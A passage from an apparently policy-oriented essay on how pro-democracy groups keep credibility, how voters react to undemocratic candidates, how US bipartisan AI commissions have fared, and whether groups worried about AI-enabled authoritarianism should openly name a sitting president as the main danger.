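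Gamboa also sets limits on her advice. In *How Oppositions Fight Back*, she writes that moderate tactics need people at home and abroad who care about democracy, and cites El Salvador, where apathy abroad helped the president take control quickly. Winning an election may not be enough, as the Venezuelan opposition found in 2024. She told Gultasli, in *By the Time the Authoritarian Threat Becomes Evident, It's Usually Too Late*, that once a government has captured the institutions, opponents should still use them but may also need to protest. In Guatemala in 2023, for example, Indigenous communities and other groups protested to defend an election result that captured authorities were trying to undo.

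### Groups in the United States

Ian Bassin and Justin Florence, who had been lawyers in Barack Obama's White House, helped launch Protect Democracy in early 2017, soon after Trump first took office. The group calls itself nonpartisan and opposed to authoritarianism. It publishes research, drafts laws and files lawsuits, and since 2025 its best-known cases have been against the Trump administration. Critics could cite its founders' careers and its cases as evidence of partisanship, though it frames its arguments around presidential power.

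Some pro-democracy groups have recruited conservatives as a partial answer to the charge of partisanship. Protect Democracy hired Amanda Carpenter, a former aide to Senator Ted Cruz. Christine Todd Whitman, a Republican former governor of New Jersey, helped found the States United Democracy Center, which works on elections. Conservative lawyers also have their own group, the Society for the Rule of Law. But many of these recruits had broken with Trump before they joined, so his supporters can dismiss them as people who had already left his side. Gamboa advises looking for "allies at the margins" of a leader's own coalition. Her example is Juan Manuel Santos, Uribe's defence minister, who succeeded him as president and departed from his policies.

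Republicans who still held office, including Mitch McConnell, the party's Senate leader, backed the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, which Protect Democracy campaigned for. The law makes clear that a vice-president can't reject a state's electoral votes, which Trump had pressed Mike Pence to do in January 2021. Kamala Harris, a Democrat, would preside over the next count, so Republicans could support the law to protect themselves.

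Government pressure has grown since then. In 2025 Trump signed orders punishing law firms for their past clients and lawyers. Four firms sued and won in the lower courts, while nine made deals to provide nearly a billion dollars of free legal work for causes the administration supported. Groups that sue the government often depend on free help from such firms. In a September 2025 memorandum on political violence, Trump told agencies to investigate organisations and their funders. The New York Times reported that month that a senior Justice Department official had asked prosecutors to plan investigations of the Open Society Foundations, which the financier George Soros founded. Orbán had spent years attacking Soros in Hungary.

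American groups under pressure won court orders within months, whereas Hungarian groups waited for a European ruling and then an election. A group that can still win in court has a strong reason to keep using the methods in the top left of Gamboa's table. Whether it should speak out more bluntly on ethical grounds is a separate question.

### What voters punish

Learning that a politician has broken democratic rules may turn away fewer voters than pro-democracy groups often assume. In an experiment reported in *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020), a national sample of Americans chose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom took undemocratic positions. Such a position reduced a candidate's vote share by about 11.7 per cent, but by only 3.5 per cent in contests with the combinations of party and policy that real elections usually offer.

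Only 13.1 per cent of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position if that meant voting for the other party. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to judge the other party more harshly than their own. Most respondents could tell which practices were undemocratic, so ignorance was not the main reason for their tolerance. They punished candidates more for affairs and unpaid taxes than for breaking democratic rules, and were especially lenient about leaders expanding their own power.

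A real election gave similar results. On the eve of a 2017 vote for Montana's only House seat, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik compared them with people who voted the next day. Voters punished him by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts. In Yale University's *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), Svolik said that nobody should therefore be surprised by how voters behaved in Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela.

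A group trying to stay nonpartisan may find it easier to win support for limits on a president's powers than to persuade voters to abandon their party. A Republican who dislikes what a Republican president is doing may refuse to vote for a Democrat but be quite willing to ask his own senator to support such a limit, because he gives up less by doing so. These studies did not test this idea.

*Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (Braley, Lenz and Adjodah, 2023) offers a reason for the leniency. In a survey of 1,973 Americans, people were more willing to break democratic norms if they thought their opponents would do so, and both parties greatly overestimated the other side's willingness. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, participants answered questions about the other party's voters and then learned what those voters had really said. Participants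 became more committed to democratic norms and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

A later and much larger study, published in Science in 2024 by Jan Voelkel and colleagues, tested 25 short treatments, chosen from 252 proposals, on 32,059 Americans. Many reduced dislike of the other party, but fewer reduced support for undemocratic practices. The treatments that worked best against undemocratic attitudes corrected false beliefs about opponents or warned of what happens when democracy collapses. Making people friendlier to opponents did not reliably make them more democratic, so an appeal for civility is no substitute for either message.

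In an essay about their study, also called *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, the researchers report that their treatment ranked first in reducing undemocratic attitudes. They also report that Democrats were sometimes hostile to reassuring Republicans, and that one participant complained the study was spreading Republican propaganda. The objection has some force, because what a party's voters say in a survey doesn't reveal what its leaders intend, and a group that reassured people about both voters and leaders would be misleading them.

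Polish voters may also be lenient toward violations of democracy because of how they define it. PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* describes a study in Poland that examined this possibility. Someone who thinks democracy means that the majority gets its way could see a judge who blocks a popular law as the one breaking the rules, and telling that voter to defend democracy would not help much.

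### Who decides that democracy is eroding?

Pro-democracy groups often support their warnings with expert ratings, which their opponents then call biased. Bright Line Watch, a project run by political scientists, asks American scholars of politics to rate the country's democracy from 0 to 100. Their average rating fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. Readers can't tell from the rating whether the scholars were responding accurately to what Trump did in his first weeks or partly to a president most of them probably dislike.

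Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised a similar doubt about the whole world in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at measures that require less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because news coverage of backsliding was heavy. They did not rule out a real decline that only judgment can detect.

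Other political scientists replied that countable facts miss most of what matters. Michael Miller argued that Little and Meng's measures work badly within democracies, where leaders now tilt elections in their favor without cancelling them. Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office, for example, could frighten journalists, but it could not fine anyone and so would hardly have registered in a count of elections. After April 2026, the same count would also capture the important fact that the ruling party lost and left office.

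Little and Meng's argument concerns a global average, so it doesn't rule out democratic erosion under any particular government. It suggests that a group should rest its case on acts that a sceptic can check, such as an ignored court order or a dismissed inspector, and use ratings only in support. Experts who have endorsed candidates will find the ratings even harder to defend.

### Practices that went with credibility

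Independence from parties seems to help groups keep their credibility, but it is hard to maintain for long. Free Courts' lawyers did careful work under Law and Justice, and some of them then had good reasons to join the government that replaced it. A group could ask its leaders to wait a year or two before taking a political post, though the new government might need their skills most in its first months.

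Applying the same standard to a friendlier government also seems to help credibility. Colombia's Constitutional Court later ruled against Santos when he tried to stop congress from amending the laws that would carry out his peace agreement. Gamboa supported the agreement but told Gultasli that she was glad about the ruling, because a president she distrusts could have used a ruling for Santos as precedent. The Helsinki Foundation similarly criticized a friendlier government over public media. But both institutions already had good reputations, so they may have been able to take these positions because people trusted them, rather than earning trust by taking them.

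Allies inside the ruling camp mattered in several countries, but they tend to appear when a leader is already in trouble. Colombian legislators turned against a third term for Uribe partly because delay had given corruption scandals time to surface, and Magyar broke with Fidesz during a scandal over a presidential pardon. A group that waits may therefore find such allies without having persuaded them.

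The voter experiments can establish cause, but they tested brief messages, not any group's reputation. The country cases follow reputations over years but can't separate their effects from those of oil money, strong courts or luck. They also favour groups that survived long enough for someone to write about them. Pollsters could fill part of this gap by asking each party's voters every year how much they trust particular groups. In Poland, such surveys could have shown whether Law and Justice voters thought less of Free Courts after its founders took office. Groups that work on AI and political power could start these surveys now, before their staff take jobs in the next administration.

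## Do bipartisan commissions on AI keep the subject out of party conflict?

Bipartisan commissions and task forces have reached agreement on AI several times since 2018, but largely by leaving out the questions most likely to divide the parties. They did not stop AI safety from becoming associated with one party. They also paid little attention to AI-enabled authoritarianism, which is an awkward subject for any group that officials appoint.

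### What makes a commission succeed

A commission is a temporary group that Congress or a president sets up to study a problem and recommend solutions. It cannot pass laws, so it affects policy only if legislators or officials adopt its ideas. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama argues that they adopt them more often than cynics expect. He thinks a commission's influence comes from respected, independent members who agree across party lines. Commissions have the most influence after a crisis, when politicians want to act but can't agree on a plan. A narrow assignment also helps, because members have less to disagree about.

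The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is an example of a successful bipartisan commission. Congress created it in 2018 to plan the country's defence against serious cyberattacks. Its 14 members were four sitting legislators from both parties, four senior officials and six outsiders. They published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020 and later drafted accompanying bills. Congress put about 25 of the recommendations into the annual defence law of January 2021, including one for a national cyber director in the White House. Trump had vetoed the bill over other matters, but members of both parties voted to override him.

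The commission had no single crisis behind it, but its legislators may have made up for that by promoting its bills in their own committees. Its subject was also politically easy, because neither party was defending foreign hackers. Even so, the project that continues its work estimated in 2025 that the share of the commission's recommendations fully in force had fallen from about half to about a third in a year, largely because the government had cut staff and money for cyber defence.

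### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the same 2018 defence law and asked it how the country should develop AI for national security. The senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 members, and two of Trump's cabinet secretaries chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

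The commission met mostly in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued it. Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee, ruled in 2019 and 2020 that it had to release records and open its meetings to the public. Critics also objected to its membership, because some members were executives at companies that could sell the government much of what the commission wanted it to buy. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI companies while he was chairman.

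In its March 2021 final report, the commission urged the government to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and to spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research by 2026. Congress had already put some of its early recommendations into the January 2021 defence law. In 2022 Congress funded American chip factories, which the commission and many others had supported. Spending on non-defence AI research stayed far below the target.

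The commission went further on surveillance than the congressional groups that followed it. It recommended that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security assess the risks that important AI systems pose to privacy and civil rights before using them, and that Congress strengthen the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. But its main example of AI-enabled repression was China, and its safeguards would work only if an administration was willing to listen to a watchdog.

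### The Senate's working group

Chuck Schumer formed the next group in 2023, without legislation, with a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators held off-the-record briefings, the first classified briefing on AI for all senators, and nine "AI Insight Forums" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). More than 150 experts took part in the forums.

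The public and the press could not attend the senators' meetings with the heads of technology companies, and both Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected. Private meetings help politicians ask basic questions and change their minds without embarrassment, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whose arguments shaped the result.

In May 2024 the four senators published a 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Senate AI Working Group, 2024), which adopted the earlier commission's target of $32 billion a year. They left most of the difficult decisions to Senate committees and, according to IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI Working Group Releases Roadmap*, called their recommendations a starting point. Reactions divided roughly by commercial interest. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024)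 found mostly criticism, with praise from some in industry, including IBM's chief executive.

The senators addressed authoritarian uses of AI mainly by proposing to ban social scoring, in which a government rates citizens' behaviour and rewards or punishes them for it. This was an easy choice because Americans associate the practice with China and no prominent American official was proposing it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, complained that social scoring was the only use the senators wanted to prohibit. It argued that any rules should also consider limits on the federal government's own use of AI. Biden was president at the time, so the think tank was applying its standard to its own side.

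### The House task force

The House had a larger group. In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, each appointed 12 members to a task force. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who later wrote the FRONTIER Act, chaired it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. In December it published 66 findings and 89 recommendations, including support for AI research, standards and workforce training.

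*Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collects 15 responses, which show how the task force's members reached agreement. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, praised the task force for rejecting alarm about "AI doom". Jason Green-Lowe, who was lobbying for safety laws, praised it for repeatedly recognising the need to reduce AI's risks. Both could be satisfied because the task force had endorsed general caution without committing Congress to much. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute found "few meaningful policy recommendations", and Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty, noted that the members had covered antitrust only in an appendix.

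Adam Thierer, the free-market analyst, liked the task force's gradual approach but said it "completely punts" on what to do about state AI laws. Five months later House Republicans passed their ten-year ban on those laws, and the question became Congress's biggest fight over AI. Discussing state laws at greater length might not have prevented that fight, but the task force's members had spent most of a year together and were better placed than most of their colleagues to look for a compromise.

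According to The Washington Times (2024), the task force recommended "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons and asked the House Armed Services Committee to hold hearings. This touches on the danger of weapons that, unlike soldiers, cannot refuse an order, but the task force was concerned with whether the military would use them responsibly. It did not examine what would happen if a president gave them an illegal order.

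### What lasted after 2025

The clearest law from this period was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI. Both congressional groups had wanted action on such images, but the bill had its own sponsors and the support of Melania Trump, so it might have passed without the groups.

Rules that Congress put into law were harder to discard than rules a president made alone. A 2020 law required the White House budget office to issue binding guidance on how agencies use AI, and Biden's officials did so in 2024. Trump's officials replaced that guidance in April 2025 but kept much of its structure, including public lists of AI uses and extra checks on "high-impact" systems. Neither version covers national security systems, which would include military robots and much surveillance.

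The AI Safety Institute had less protection. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it, so the commerce secretary could rename it and change its priorities. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have written the institute into law with $100 million a year for three years.

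The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog that Schmidt's commission had wanted to strengthen, lost its bipartisan membership even though the law allows no more than three of its five members to come from one party. Members serve six-year terms, but in January 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats. That left one member, too few for the board to start new reviews. In July an appeals court let the removals stand while removed members challenged them.

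### Rival bodies in 2026

In December 2025 Jeffries said that Republicans had "abandoned" the House task force (MLex, *US House Democrats launch 2026 commission on AI and the 'innovation economy'*, 2025). He set up a new group, which Fox called a "Democrat-only commission" in *Gottheimer will co-chair new House Dem commission on AI* (2025). Lieu became a co-chair alongside Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. News coverage of its first meeting, republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026), treated it as preparation for the midterms.

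The Democrats' AI panel drew the same suspicion of industry influence as the earlier groups. Jeffries had promised to work with "the innovation community", and Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) reported that Gottheimer held shares worth up to tens of millions of dollars in technology companies that wanted to block state AI laws. The New Republic noted that Leading the Future's Democratic arm also endorsed him.

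Lieu's career shows how the middle ground shrank. In 2023 he sponsored a bill, which never passed, to create a national AI commission with ten members chosen by each party. In 2024 he led the task force with Obernolte. When Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June 2026, Lieu and his new co-chairs declined to support it, saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026)). Their statement left the word "Democratic" out of the group's name, so a reader could easily have taken the group for an official committee of the whole House.

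The White House formed its own body in October. Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, among the other members. Scott Kupor, another member, is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice-President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

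Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that the force has 120 days to produce a report, which would make it due around the beginning of February 2027. Trump wants the force to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, so its report may reflect views from outside the administration. But it has no seats for Democrats and no independence from the president. Presidents ordinarily coordinate their officials this way, but the force is poorly suited to judging whether those officials could abuse AI.

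| Body | Who chooses the members | How far it is bipartisan |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 | Committee leaders from both parties, plus two cabinet secretaries | In law and membership |
| Senate working group, 2023–2024 | Four senators who organised themselves | In membership, two from each party |
| House task force, 2024 | The Speaker and the Democratic leader | In membership, 12 from each party |
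| House Democrats' commission, from 2025 | The Democratic leader | Not bipartisan |
| Super Intelligence Force, from 2026 | The president | Not bipartisan |
| Warner–Rounds commission, proposed in 2026 | Party leaders in Congress | In law and membership, but not equally |

The bill in the last row, by Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Rounds, would set up a commission on AI and the economy. According to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker would each appoint three members of Congress, and the two minority leaders would each appoint two. Those ten would choose outside experts. A party that controlled both chambers, as Republicans did when the senators introduced the bill and Democrats will from January, would appoint six of the ten. The commission would report on jobs within seven months and make its final recommendations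 within 13. It would focus on the workforce, though its long list of subjects includes standards for evaluating the government's adoption of AI.

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird 2026) proposes a commission with a wider remit and six months to make its first report. Zoë Baird, who worked for Biden's commerce secretary, wants congressional leaders, former officials, companies and public interest groups to serve on it. The commission would consider the government's role, the duties of AI developers and users, information sharing, and agreements with other countries, including China. Baird does not include the question of how to stop the government itself from abusing AI. A commission could cover that under users' duties, but she discusses enforcement only against private companies.

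### When officeholders judge officeholders

Presidents and legislators decide who sits on most commissions, what the commissions may study and whether they get documents. Both have reason to avoid a commission that might find them dangerous. In *Presidential Commissions and National Security* (2006), the political scientist Kenneth Kitts describes how presidents have used commissions to limit political damage to themselves.

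Two investigations of American intelligence agencies in 1975 show how much it matters which body investigates. After newspapers revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans, President Gerald Ford appointed a commission led by his own vice-president, Nelson Rockefeller. The commission confirmed that the agency had broken the law, but before its report came out, White House staff removed a long section on plots to assassinate foreign leaders.

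The Senate held its own inquiry through a committee of six Democrats and five Republicans, chaired by Frank Church, a Democrat. The committee could subpoena witnesses and documents, and it found abuses under presidents of both parties going back to Franklin Roosevelt. Congress then set up permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, required court approval for much surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the country.

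Church's inquiry had a rare opportunity, because Richard Nixon had resigned the year before and few Republicans still wanted to protect him. Its findings also embarrassed both parties, which helped. A commission on government AI could copy this by examining every administration since 2017, which would cover Trump and Biden. If most of the serious abuses had happened under one of them, the members would still have to say so.

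After Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, a Democrat and a Republican in the House negotiated a bill for a commission to investigate, with five members chosen by each party. The commission could issue subpoenas only if its leaders from both sides agreed or a majority of members voted for it. The House passed the bill with 35 Republican votes, but only six Republican senators supported it, leaving it six votes short of the 60 it needed. The House then created a committee with two Republicans, both critics of Trump, and most of their party dismissed its findings.

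Giving each party an equal number of seats was not enough to prevent party conflict when the inquiry concerned a man who still led his party. The September 11 commission, which Baird offers as a model, had an easier task. It also had five members from each party, but it said it did not aim to blame individuals, and its report was unanimous. A commission that writes rules for future presidents might likewise win support that one investigating the current president could not. But others would have to find out what the government is already doing with AI.

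### Choosing a design

Giving each party equal appointments stops the majority from writing the report alone, but it lets either side block a finding. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, of which one party can hold at most three, and it needs four votes to act. It has often deadlocked on important cases. Deadlock does less harm to a commission that only makes recommendations, since members who disagree can publish their reasons.

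The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's experience suggests that fixed terms are weak protection when the president can dismiss members. Congress could instead place a commission in the legislative branch, where the president has no such power. Such a commission would be less open, because the freedom of information law that the Electronic Privacy Information Center used against Schmidt's commission applies only to executive agencies.

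A commission studying the abuse of power through AI would need subpoena power more than most. A commission on AI research can rely on companies that want to be heard, but this one would need to see what instructions officials give to government AI systems and what they ask suppliers to remove, and officials may refuse to show it. Even if the commission could issue subpoenas, a dispute with the White House could last longer than the commission.

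A president can also veto a bill that creates a commission to examine him. A private commission would avoid this problem. Baird describes a task force convened in April 2002, before the September 11 commission existed, by the Markle Foundation, which she then led. Within six months it had planned how intelligence agencies could share information while protecting civil liberties, and agencies began to use its recommendations. A private commission on AI could choose former judges, officers and officials from both parties without asking anyone in office. It could not compel evidence, and given the attacks on Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, its critics would look first at who funded it.

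Either chamber of Congress can create a committee without the president's signature. Some lawmakers have suggested a select committee on AI, according to The New Republic. From 2019 to 2022 the House had a committee on modernising Congress with six members from each party, which needed a two-thirds vote to make a recommendation. It made about 200, and the House adopted many. The committee dealt with subjects such as staff pay and schedules, which are much less threatening than limits on a president, but its members were agreeing on rules for themselves.

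When Democrats take control in January, they could offer Republicans the same terms for a committee that would write rules on government AI to take effect in 2029. They could investigate current uses through the ordinary committees, which they will control. Republicans might still refuse to take part, particularly while those investigations were under way, but they would be turning down equal seats on a committee whose rules might first apply to a Democratic president.

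## Should a group stay nonpartisan when one leader looks like the main danger?

Staying nonpartisan means taking no side between parties or candidates. A group that works on AI-enabled authoritarianism can usually do that and still name a president and report how he has used his power, though people who argue about nonpartisanship often confuse it with silence about what a president does. Deciding whether to call him the main danger is harder. It depends on how big the threat is, what access the group would lose, and whether its warning would change anything.

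Members of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the movement's main discussion site, have argued about this for years. In 2020, one member posted advice on helping Democrats beat Trump and withdrew it after others voted it down almost to zero within 12 hours. He then wrote *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?* (2020), about whether the movement should take sides at all. Members started several more threads after Trump returned to office.

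### The case for restraint

The most practical reason to stay nonpartisan is access to whoever governs. Ozy Brennan, who writes the newsletter Thing of Things, believes that Trump is consolidating power in the executive branch and urges American readers to donate to particular candidates, mostly Democrats. But Brennan's *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (2025) makes an exception for anyone able to serve in Trump's administration. Brennan says they should not donate, because donations are public, and should probably take the job. Brennan thinks Trump's first term resembled an ordinary Republican one because so many officials resisted his authoritarian instincts.

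Keeping access also helps if a government changes its position. Platformer described how the administration went from sneering at AI safety to arranging reviews of new models in less than a year. A group that had publicly given up on the administration in 2025 would have found it harder to advise on those reviews.

Staying nonpartisan also protects colleagues. One reply to the 2020 post described the movement's usual work as a few thousand people seeking technical roles and avoiding big fights. It warned that if the public linked the movement to one party, a bill on long-term security that might have passed quietly could become a large battle, harming people who had never mentioned the election. This fear seems reasonable, because in the experiments on journal endorsements, Trump supporters lost some trust in scientists who had endorsed nobody.

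The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Being Nonpartisan* adds the moral argument that tying a cause to one party increases hostility between the parties, and that conflict is a major source of suffering. The center still wants people to take strong positions, but asks them to avoid identifying with a political tribe and to avoid sweeping stories, whether about the evils of capitalism or about moral decay.

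A group can also misjudge a leader, especially if its members mostly vote the same way. The 2020 post blamed Trump for the country's poor response to COVID-19, noting that 17 of the 18 states with the most cases per person had voted for him. A reader ranked states by deaths instead and found that about eight of the 12 worst-hit, including the top four, had not voted for him. Neither measure is clearly fairer, since the first outbreaks hit large cities when few tests were available, but the post used the one that suited its argument. Few readers were likely to object, since fewer than 1 per cent of respondents to the movement's 2019 survey called themselves right-wing. One participant said he was afraid to say anything positive about Trump, even in private.

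American law also bars 501(c)(3) charities from campaigning for or against candidates, though they may discuss policy. *Politics is an EA blindspot* notes that many advocacy groups also run a sister organisation that can campaign.

But restraint doesn't reliably prevent attacks. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites Pete Hegseth's and David Sacks's attacks on effective altruism as examples of tribal politics. The movement's forum had already limited partisan discussion for years because, as Gertler explained in *Politics on the EA Forum*, such discussion polarises a community and takes up its attention. The movement's largest donors had given heavily to Democrats, which probably mattered more to critics than the forum's rules. Restraint also suits some subjects better than others. A malaria charity can do most of its work without discussing the president's character, but someone who studies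 how a head of state could stage a coup with AI has to discuss that office.

### The case for candour

A warning that leaves out the person most likely to cause the harm misleads people who rely on it. Suppose a researcher privately thinks the sitting president accounts for most of the risk over the next few years, but writes only about generals and chief executives. Even if everything in the report is true, a legislator who trusts it will work on the wrong safeguards. *Politics is an EA blindspot* adds that people who aim for nonpartisanship in public can't give their honest opinions, and that audiences notice when someone is inauthentic. That is plausible, but the piece cites no test of it.

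Effective altruists often defer to senior members, so silence from prominent people can also lead newcomers to conclude that politics doesn't matter, or that the movement has missed something obvious. In 2026 the owner of a Toronto landscaping firm, who also took part in local anti-fascist work, raised this concern in *Why isn't anti-fascism a bigger topic at EAG events*. (EAG is EA Global, the movement's conference series.) After the author brought up the subject at a conference table, another attendee booked a meeting to thank them. The author suspects a collective illusion, in which many people privately reject a norm but follow it because they think everyone else accepts it.

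An organiser of an unofficial event on democracy held alongside the conference replied that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA Global, had barred talks on democracy there and cited the rules for charities. Those rules allow such talks, and the organiser thought the Centre was really afraid of angering the administration. Another person passed on a Centre employee's guess that haste was to blame. These are participants' accounts, not the Centre's. If fear was the reason, citing the charity rules gave outsiders the wrong impression of both the law and how worried the Centre's staff were.

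The last argument for candour is that people won't analyse politics if they can't discuss it. Members most often cite the 2025 cuts to foreign aid by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team Elon Musk led. *Politics is an EA blindspot* says the cuts surprised most people in the movement, although they were probably the decade's biggest event in global health. Its author had spent an hour or two on the subject before the 2024 election and estimated that aid would be about $16 billion lower over a Trump term than under Kamala Harris. That estimate assumed that Trump would return to his earlier spending levels, so it didn't account for Musk's cuts.

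Other members asked what a better forecast would have achieved. One thought winning over members of Congress would have done almost nothing to stop the cuts, and a friendship with Musk might have done more. The author largely agreed but thought aid groups with plans ready might have kept more of PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, running. This modest claim is probably the best argument for candid analysis, which can help people prepare even if it doesn't change a leader's mind. People who work on AI could prepare in the same way for an official demanding that government systems put the president's orders above the law.

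Candour about one leader can easily turn into a loyalty test. One reply to *Politics is an EA blindspot* said that nobody could coherently be both an effective altruist and a Trump supporter. A movement that adopted that position would lose the help of a Republican congressional aide who likes Trump and also wants limits on armed robots, and her help is worth more than that of another Democrat who already agrees.

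### People who doubt that Trump is exceptional

The fullest conservative reply comes from a commenter on Thing of Things who voted against Trump in 2024, mainly because he had tried to overturn the 2020 election, but who thinks Trump's second term is "looking very good for American democracy". The commenter argues that voters can remove a president but not a prosecutor or the head of a statistics agency, and that the Constitution gives the president all of the executive power. On this view, officials the president can't dismiss escape democratic control, and Trump returns power to the voters by taking charge of them. The argument is worth taking seriously for anyone worried about unchecked power, because an agency that answers to nobody is also dangerous.

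The commenter also accuses Democrats of breaking the rules first, by prosecuting Trump over the hush money paid to Stormy Daniels and by declining to collect student debts. A sceptic in the thread on whether American democracy is at risk distrusts the evidence because, in their experience, journalists have reported ordinary acts by Trump as extraordinary and chosen the worst reading of anything ambiguous.

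The argument about accountability is strong on dismissing officials but much weaker on everything else. Citizens can also restrain a president through courts, Congress's control of spending and fair elections, and the commenter's theory gives no reason to weaken these. The commenter's claim that Trump merely chose which lawyers the government would employ doesn't describe his orders punishing law firms for their past clients. The sceptic in the earlier thread had seen no serious risk that Trump would harass former officials. By December 2025, the commenter on Brennan's post accepted that prosecuting people who had investigated Trump had damaged democracy, but still blamed Democrats for starting it.

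If each party copies the other's worst behaviour, who started it matters little for the future, and the case for rules that bind both parties gets stronger. Brennan and the commenter also agree on more than their tone suggests. Both condemn the attempt to overturn the 2020 election, and the commenter promises to "join the resistance" if Trump really gets a third term.

### What the answer turns on

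A simple calculation shows why people who share the same fears can still disagree about speaking out:

value of naming the leader = (chance of a power grab × harm it would do × share of that chance the warning removes) − (fall in the chance of winning a safeguard × value of the safeguard)

The numbers in this example are made up. A power grab would do 10,000 points of harm. A research group has contacts in the administration and hopes to win a rule on AI tools that could help design dangerous pathogens. The rule would be worth 200 points whoever is president. If the group names the president as the main danger, its chance of winning the rule falls from 3 to 1 per cent.

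| Case (made-up numbers) | Chance of a power grab | Share the warning removes | Fall in chance of winning the rule | Gain | Loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 0.5% | 2 points | 2.5 | 4 | Don't name him |
| Larger threat | 10% | 0.5% | 2 points | 5 | 4 | Name him |
| Little access to lose | 5% | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 2.5 | 0.4 | Name him |
| Huge threat, ineffective warning | 50% | 0.05% | 2 points | 2.5 | 4 | Don't name him |

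In the last case, the threat is ten times as large as at the start, but the group should still hold back because its warning would have little effect. Many of the forum's doubters make this argument. The writer of a reply in *Averting autocracy in the United States of America* hated Trump "as much as anyone" but thought effective altruists could make little difference when so many powerful groups already opposed him. A reader of Birnbaum (2024), in *EAs Shouldn't Talk About (Most) Politics*, thought the small benefit of joining a popular fight would not make up for the harm to less popular causes. The argument applies less to AI-enabled coups, because far fewer people can explain how a government could build secret loyalties into its AI systems than can criticise Trump.

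The result also changes if the group wants its access for a different purpose. Suppose the safeguard is a limit on how presidents may use AI that would remove a fifth of the threat. With a 5 per cent threat, the limit is worth 100 points, so reducing the chance of winning it by two percentage points loses 2 points, while speaking gains 2.5. With a 10 per cent threat, both figures double. Speaking is better at any size of threat, because a more dangerous president makes the warning and the safeguard more valuable by the same proportion. People with this aim can therefore compare how much the warning and the safeguard would restrain the president without first agreeing on how dangerous he is.

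The formula leaves out the harm that speaking does to others. If 20 other groups each lost 0.1 points of trust, the total loss would be 2 points, enough to reverse the answer in the "larger threat" case. The formula also gives no weight to honesty for its own sake. Some researchers will refuse to publish a misleading list of dangers whatever the result, and they may be right.

Nobody has good figures to put into it. Brennan cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 10 per cent chance that the United States will no longer be a democracy by 2030. *Destabilization of the United States* reports that Mike Berkowitz, who runs a network of donors to pro-democracy work, believed in 2022 that American democracy had a 50 per cent chance of failing. These estimates are probably based on different definitions of failure, and neither concerns AI. The share of the threat that one group's warning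 removes is even less certain, and nobody on the forum has tried to measure it.

### Criticising acts and not parties

Robert Wright, who writes the newsletter Nonzero, shows how a writer can warn about one leader and stay nonpartisan. In June 2026 Trump used export controls to take Anthropic's model Fable off the market, saying it could be a cyberthreat in the wrong hands. His administration kept access to Mythos, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions. Nonzero's *Trump's time-release AI power grab* warns that a president with such authority could keep the best AI for himself and use it for repression, for example to run political bots that better evade detection. Wright found no evidence that Trump had done so. He had also argued in The Washington Post that the suspension might be justified, because Fable could help someone make a biological weapon.

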